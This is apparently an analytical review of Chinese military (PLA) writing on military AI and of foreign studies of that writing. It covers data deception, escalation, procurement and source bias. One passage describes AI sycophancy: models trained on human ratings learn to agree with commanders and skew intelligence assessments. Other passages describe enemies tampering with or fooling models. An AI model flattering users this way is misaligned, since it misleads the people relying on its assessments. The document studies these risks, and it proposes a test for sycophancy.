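Takagi differs from Wang and colleagues on how much PLA authors discuss risk, but the articles Takagi read describe several dangers in some detail. One is the lack of usable data. Many machine-learning methods need examples that people have labeled, such as a thousand radio signals marked "headquarters" or "supply unit". Reconnaissance and intercepted communications arrive without labels, and some are incomplete or corrupted.

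The wartime data that Yuan Yi and his co-authors count on would help, but some of it would be what the enemy wanted the PLA to see. PLA Daily authors warn that camouflage and deception mix false data with true and that armies have trouble telling them apart. They also see a weakness in the learning methods' reliance on correlations. A system might learn that headquarters transmit more than other units, and an enemy who guessed this could fool it by putting a busy transmitter in an empty field.

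An enemy can also attack the system directly. Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin (2026) warn of data leaks, network attacks and tampering with algorithms in a November PLA Daily essay on strategic management, meaning the planning and resourcing of the armed forces. Unlike a decoy, which feeds false data to a sound model, tampering corrupts the model itself, so even accurate reports can lead to bad advice. They recommend encryption, access controls and constant monitoring. They also want algorithms to adjust strategic plans automatically, and although they ask for clear lines of authority and responsibility, they do not name anyone who must approve an adjustment. Their essay allows AI more latitude in strategy than the AMS group did in 2019.

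Better displays can make these errors harder to spot. According to a PLA Daily essay of 5 November 2026, *Uncertainty in Intelligentized Operational Command* (透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性), uncertainty remains at every link of the chain of command but is better hidden. For example, when a staff officer is unsure, the commander may still see a firm red dot on a screen.

Some PLA authors answer such worries with an analogy to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which stopped being a problem once cars replaced carriages. They think many problems of conventional warfare may disappear in the same way. The analogy is a poor answer to deception, because an enemy has a reason to deceive whatever technology replaces the old one.

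### When language models get things wrong

A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training text. PLA Daily authors in Takagi's survey warn that ChatGPT cannot recognize its own errors or update itself in real time. They also warn that it gives more or less random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. The abstract of *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*, a Chinese study of such tools in command and control, predicts large gains in intelligence work but warns of possible "catastrophic consequences".

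Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei of AMS co-wrote *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang Huaping et al., 2024) with researchers from two civilian universities. The team found that the language models in use invented too much to be applied directly to military intelligence from public sources. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records and used them to train ChatBIT, a specialized model built on LLaMA-13B from the American company Meta.

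ChatBIT beat another model, Vicuna-13B, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Those scores are weak evidence that ChatBIT invents fewer facts, because an answer with the wrong number of missile launchers would still score well if the rest of its wording matched. Both models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the comparison shows more about what worried the researchers than about what current models can do.

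### Loss of control and escalation

Takagi found that PLA authors repeatedly warn that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions. The causes they give include faults in design or manufacture and bias in the training data. Some add that AI does not understand the laws of war and has no empathy, so a weapon that ran out of control might kill civilians indiscriminately. They propose keeping a human in the loop to address these risks.

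That remedy needs a working connection. If the enemy jams the link between an officer and a drone, the drone must either stop, which makes jamming an easy defense, or carry on unsupervised. If it carried on, the self-updating aircraft that Yuan Yi and his co-authors imagine would be changing its behavior while no commander could object.

Escalation can happen even when every weapon works as intended. PLA Daily authors fear that unmanned weapons will make unintended first strikes more likely and that military operations will outpace political leaders. In a hypothetical case, a patrol drone might mistake a close pass for an attack and fire, and the two sides might exchange more shots within seconds, before their leaders learned of the first. Zhang Long also thinks AI may lower the threshold for war.

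Keeping a commander in the loop does less to prevent unwanted escalation, because an officer can approve each shot for sound tactical reasons and still take the country further into a war than its leaders would have chosen. To prevent that, political leaders must set limits in advance, or officers must pause long enough to consult them, and any pause gives up some of the speed that made AI attractive.

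### A machine that agrees with the commander

*Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article on military decision aids in the journal *Global Policy*, defines sycophancy as an AI model's tendency to match its user's views even when they are wrong. PLA Daily called it a "severe threat" on 9 June 2026, according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026). The newspaper traced it to the way developers train models and to feedback from users. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree.

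PLA Daily warned that sycophantic models could distort assessments and ignore alternatives, confirming choices that commanders had already made. For example, a commander who already expects the enemy in the north might ask a model to assess a northern attack. A sycophantic model would stress the reports that support this expectation and pass over signs of movement in the south. PLA Daily expected more miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence and wargaming.

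This danger is a particular problem for the argument from responsibility because it affects the commander, who is supposed to be the safeguard. More time doesn't help much if the commander spends it reading answers that agree with him. A staff could test for the problem by having two officers give the model the same reports, one expecting an attack in the north and the other in the south. If the assessments differ, the model is fitting them to the officers' expectations rather than to the evidence.

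## How foreign researchers have used the writings

The PLA keeps most of its plans for AI secret, so foreign researchers study what its officers publish. The first studies relied on one specialist reading widely. Most later ones are corpus studies, which draw conclusions from a defined body of texts, such as all the theory articles a newspaper printed in one year. Corpus studies are easier to check, but their results depend heavily on which texts are chosen.

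### Early studies

For her 2017 report, Kania used almost every kind of open Chinese-language source, from news reports and government plans to technical papers and articles by civilian and military scholars. This breadth suited a new subject, because nobody yet knew which journals or terms would matter, but readers could not tell from it how typical a quoted passage was. In 2021 Kania wrote that her understanding of intelligentization had developed since early 2017, and that PLA authors use the word in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways.

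Thomas (2020), in *The Chinese Way of War*, a report for the US Army, reviewed more than 400 article titles from *China Military Science*, starting in 1999. Among those from 1999 to 2003, he found 21 on "high-tech local war", three on active defense and one on People's War, a traditional Maoist theme. He inferred that the PLA had turned its attention to how to win a modern conflict. Such counts show which subjects the journal covered, but not the arguments in the articles.

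Pollpeter and Kerrigan made a more systematic study in 2021 for CNA, an American research organization. They searched Chinese media for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" and analyzed 52 articles from six outlets, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily. The study covered the period from 18 October 2017, the day Xi told a Party congress that the PLA should speed up military intelligentization, to December 2020. Teaming between people and machines was one of the most common themes, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles. Most authors wanted people to stay in command, above all in strategy, but a minority expected machines to replace them completely. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligentized warfare.

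For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 in which Chinese defense specialists discussed obstacles to military AI. These specialists hoped AI would let China overtake the United States, but many thought the PLA was behind. They complained of poor data, weak sensors, missing technical standards and inadequate testing. Only 20 of the 59 articles came from people affiliated with the PLA, while 16 came from the defense industry and 12 from civilian universities, so the study is better evidence of what Chinese defense specialists think than of what the PLA thinks.

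Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also treated authors' recommendations as signs of PLA weakness. That is a sensible way to read censored writing, but it can mislead. An engineer who recommends research on underwater sensors may believe China's are bad, or may want funding for the next project.

### Translations

Readers who don't know Chinese depend on a few translation programs. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank and a leading translator of military texts, translated the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the NDU textbook that Mayer analyzed. It also translates individual PLA Daily essays. CSET translates Chinese policy documents, including the outline of the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. *OE Watch*, a US Army publication, summarizes articles from the PLA press. Volunteers have also contributed translations,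 including an AI-assisted one of Rong and Hu's essay on AGI.

English translations and news reports can make an essay seem more authoritative than it is. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February on an "internal Chinese military report" about the future of air war. The text was an essay by Chai Shan that PLA Daily had published the previous September. The China Aerospace Studies Institute had translated it and commented that it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". PLA Daily has been publicly distributed since 1987, as the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* notes, so the essay was not internal. The institute's comment is fair if it means that editors found the essay acceptable, but a reader could easily conclude that the PLA had adopted Chai's forecast.

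### Do PLA authors worry about escalation?

Two recent studies reach nearly opposite conclusions. One, by Takagi, examined all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132, or 36 percent, mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty dealt with military decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with cognitive domain operations and 10 with battlefield awareness. Takagi concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's weaknesses and extensively discusses runaway weapons, unintended first strikes and escalation. Some American experts had suggested that Chinese theorists overlook these weaknesses.

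Takagi chose 2023 because Xi had mentioned intelligentization three times at the Party congress of October 2022. He is wrong that the 2017 congress did not mention it, since Pollpeter and Kerrigan begin their corpus with Xi's report to that congress. The error does not affect Takagi's counts, but it makes the leadership's interest look newer than it was.

For RAND, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with PLA Daily and state television reports found by keyword search. They found frequent discussion of scarce data, cyberattacks and officers who do not understand AI, but little about escalation, political instability, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or "uncontrolled AI agency", which they described as potential blind spots.

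The choice of sources probably explains most of the difference. An article in *Tactical Missile Technology* on how drones should divide up their targets would not be expected to discuss whether the drones might start a war. That question belongs on a theory page, and Takagi covered a full year of theory articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who also relied mostly on PLA Daily, likewise found authors who thought AI would encourage first strikes and make war more likely. Bresnick found worries about escalation in journals, but he had searched for AI together with "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would turn up articles on the subject.

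The difference in years matters less, because PLA authors kept writing about the subject after 2023. Wang and colleagues themselves quote a PLA Daily essay of September 2024 in which three NUDT authors warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action abroad. Rong and Hu's essay, which also warns of first strikes, appeared in the period RAND covered too.

The researchers' methods also affected their findings to some extent. Takagi collected everything in one category for a year, whereas Wang and colleagues started with some journals and added others later, looking mainly for work on targeting and logistics. When Wang and colleagues could not get the full text, they used an abstract or summary, which may omit an author's doubts. They acknowledge these limits and say they cannot determine why the topics are missing. PLA researchers may lack interest in them, write about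 them only in classified or internal journals, or leave them to civilian specialists in AI safety.

The two studies may also mean different things by loss of control. Takagi's examples are malfunctioning weapons. "Uncontrolled AI agency" is a phrase more common in debates about AGI, where people fear a system that pursues its own goals. A PLA author could worry a great deal about faulty drones without ever considering that kind of system.

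Neither study counts the articles that discuss risk, so they don't show how common such articles are. The evidence does suggest that escalation is a familiar subject among PLA Daily's theorists but rare in the engineering journals, so "blind spot" fairly describes the journals RAND reviewed but not the PLA as a whole.

### How often does PLA Daily defend human command?

Lim used a much larger collection of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim first narrowed it to about 57,000 articles by searching for Chinese terms related to AI, command and Party control. Lim then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides", to find articles that gave the final decision or responsibility to a person. The table shows Lim's counts and the shares calculated from them.

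| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second group as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Lim emphasizes the 3.4-fold rise and writes that PLA Daily insists on human command more often as it writes more about intelligent warfare. Most of the rise came from the newspaper publishing more about AI. If the share of AI articles insisting on human command had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025. Growth in AI coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, and the higher share accounts for the other 36. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of those articles that assert the commander's authority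 rose only slightly.

Even these shares are rough. The larger group includes any article that mentions unmanned systems, even a report about a drone carrying supplies. For the smaller group, Lim lists "human-in-the-loop" among the phrases that signal human authority. But the PLA Daily essay of February 2020 on "data in the loop" uses the phrase only to describe informatized operations, and a keyword search could mistake that for a defense of human command. Lim acknowledges that the figures measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way and do not replace a close reading.

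The figures also leave out disagreement. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, but Takagi found authors in the same newspaper who expected AI eventually to dominate battlefield decisions. Those authors may be few, and counting phrases that affirm human command cannot show how many.

### The missing link between purges and bad data

Lim found no PLA Daily article that connected the purges of senior officers with false data in military AI, although the newspaper covers both AI data and falsification. About 340 articles connect AI with training data, data quality or similar subjects, and the yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Articles that mentioned AI and false reporting together were about civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical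 faults.

An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may report that 90 of his 100 trucks work when only 60 do. Software that plans an operation from his report will then count on 30 trucks that cannot move. A system that finds submarines from sensor data would not have this problem, and Lim applies the argument mainly to software that depends on human reporting.

Lim considers two explanations for the silence. PLA authors may see the problem but be unable to publish it, because doing so would blame Xi's own campaign. Or they may not have seen it. Lim says that open sources cannot settle which is right, but the first explanation seems more likely. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units lie about their readiness.

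Lim adds that an army cannot address a problem it cannot name in its own press. This claim is less certain, because officers might still discuss the problem in internal journals. Wang and colleagues offer such discussion as one explanation for the gaps they found.

### What the PLA tries to buy

Researchers can check the writings against procurement records. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related projects. They translated the documents with a language model, then reviewed a large subset by hand to find projects in command, sensing, targeting, communications and cyber operations. They also consulted the Chinese originals.

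Procurement requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than essays, because a military buyer has asked for something specific. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate many machines. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. They also found projects to predict political unrest from news and social media, and many requests for tools to make or detect deepfakes. The deepfake requests fit the interest in cognitive domain operations that Takagi found in PLA Daily.

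Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any of the requested projects produced a system that the PLA adopted. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. The data include no classified documents. The requests are no longer online, and the report omits citations to individual ones, so outsiders cannot check them as they can check a newspaper article.

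The requests and the newspaper seem to conflict over why the PLA wants decision aids. Probasco and colleagues write in their summary that the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but later in the report they say only that it "may be" interested for that reason. The same three researchers argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders may use AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim replies that PLA Daily's own writers reject using AI as a substitute for competent officers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had earlier found that none of their 52 articles proposed AI as a remedy for poor officers.

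This conflict is smaller than Lim suggests. A battalion commander who struggles to judge a situation could let software draft three plans and then choose among them. This would make up for some of his weakness and leave him the final authority that PLA Daily writers insist on. A request for such software describes what it should do but need not explain why the buyer wants it, so researchers can only infer the motive.

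The procurement records are also relevant to Lim's worry about false reports. Several of the strategic tools would draw on news, social media and commercial data, which dishonest unit reports would not directly corrupt. A tool for planning the PLA's own operations would be more vulnerable to false reports, because it would need accurate figures on things like how many trucks work.

### Censorship, propaganda and access

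Bresnick warns that Chinese authors may censor themselves and that the state can remove entire publications. This makes it much harder to interpret the lack of writing on a subject than to interpret what was published. A published warning about runaway drones shows that an editor allowed it, but if researchers find no such warning, perhaps nobody thought of it, nobody dared to submit it, or a censor removed it.

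Some texts may also be meant to mislead foreigners. Thomas thinks that the 2015 defense white paper probably contains propaganda, and he calls the 2019 paper's account of China's unfinished mechanization "a total fabrication". He cites the old stratagem of appearing weak when strong. But the same reasoning could be used to dismiss any admission of weakness. Bresnick reasonably replies that authors who write in Chinese for other defense specialists are unlikely to misrepresent technology deliberately. A white paper for foreign readers therefore deserves more suspicion than a journal article about faulty sensors.

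Limited access to sources especially affects the studies of journal articles. Bresnick used a 30 March 2023 snapshot of CNKI, a large Chinese academic database, and notes that it may miss newer or more specialized journals. The RAND researchers often could not get full texts online.

Search terms and their translations also affect which articles a study finds. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that "intelligent warfare" tends to mean the use of AI in fighting, while "military intelligentization" covers every military use of AI, so a search for only one term would produce a different corpus than a search for both. Bresnick's appendix lists the Chinese word for "deterrence" beside the English "nuclear weapons". If the search used the Chinese word as printed, it could have missed some articles on nuclear weapons and machine learning.

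### No study isolates AMS authors

None of these studies treats AMS authors as a separate group. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), for example, compare military writing from 2014 to 2024 by country, China against Russia, in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* They sort it by theme into "core assumptions", such as the Chinese expectation that unmanned weapons will do more of the fighting. They even credit NDU with *The Science of Military Strategy* while citing the 2013 edition, which is from AMS.

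| Study | How it sorts the texts | Treatment of AMS authors |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | By topic and by China's leader at the time | Mixed with other contributors to the AMS journal |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | By theme | Over a quarter of the articles, with no separate analysis |
| Bresnick | By obstacle to military AI | AMS not among the seven most common affiliations |
| Takagi | By use of AI | Not separated |
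| Puranen and Kukkola | By country and theme | Not separated |
| Wang and colleagues | By military function | One AMS center in a list of affiliations |
| Lim | By keyword | Not separated |

Sorting by journal would not solve the problem, because *China Military Science* publishes authors from several institutions. The articles from it that Thomas discusses include one on controlling war by an AMS research group, one on biological technology by a medical university adviser and student, and one on strategic guidelines by a professor at the PLA's Nanjing Political Science Academy.

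Pollpeter and Kerrigan come closest to describing an AMS position. Their corpus includes at least three articles from a weekly series on military data that AMS published in PLA Daily in the fall of 2019. The AMS authors wanted common data formats, centralized databases and tests of whether data were authentic. However, because the series was planned, it could inflate both the academy's share of the corpus and its apparent interest in data. A more reliable account would require sorting the articles by the authors' institutions, which the PLA Daily website often does not list.
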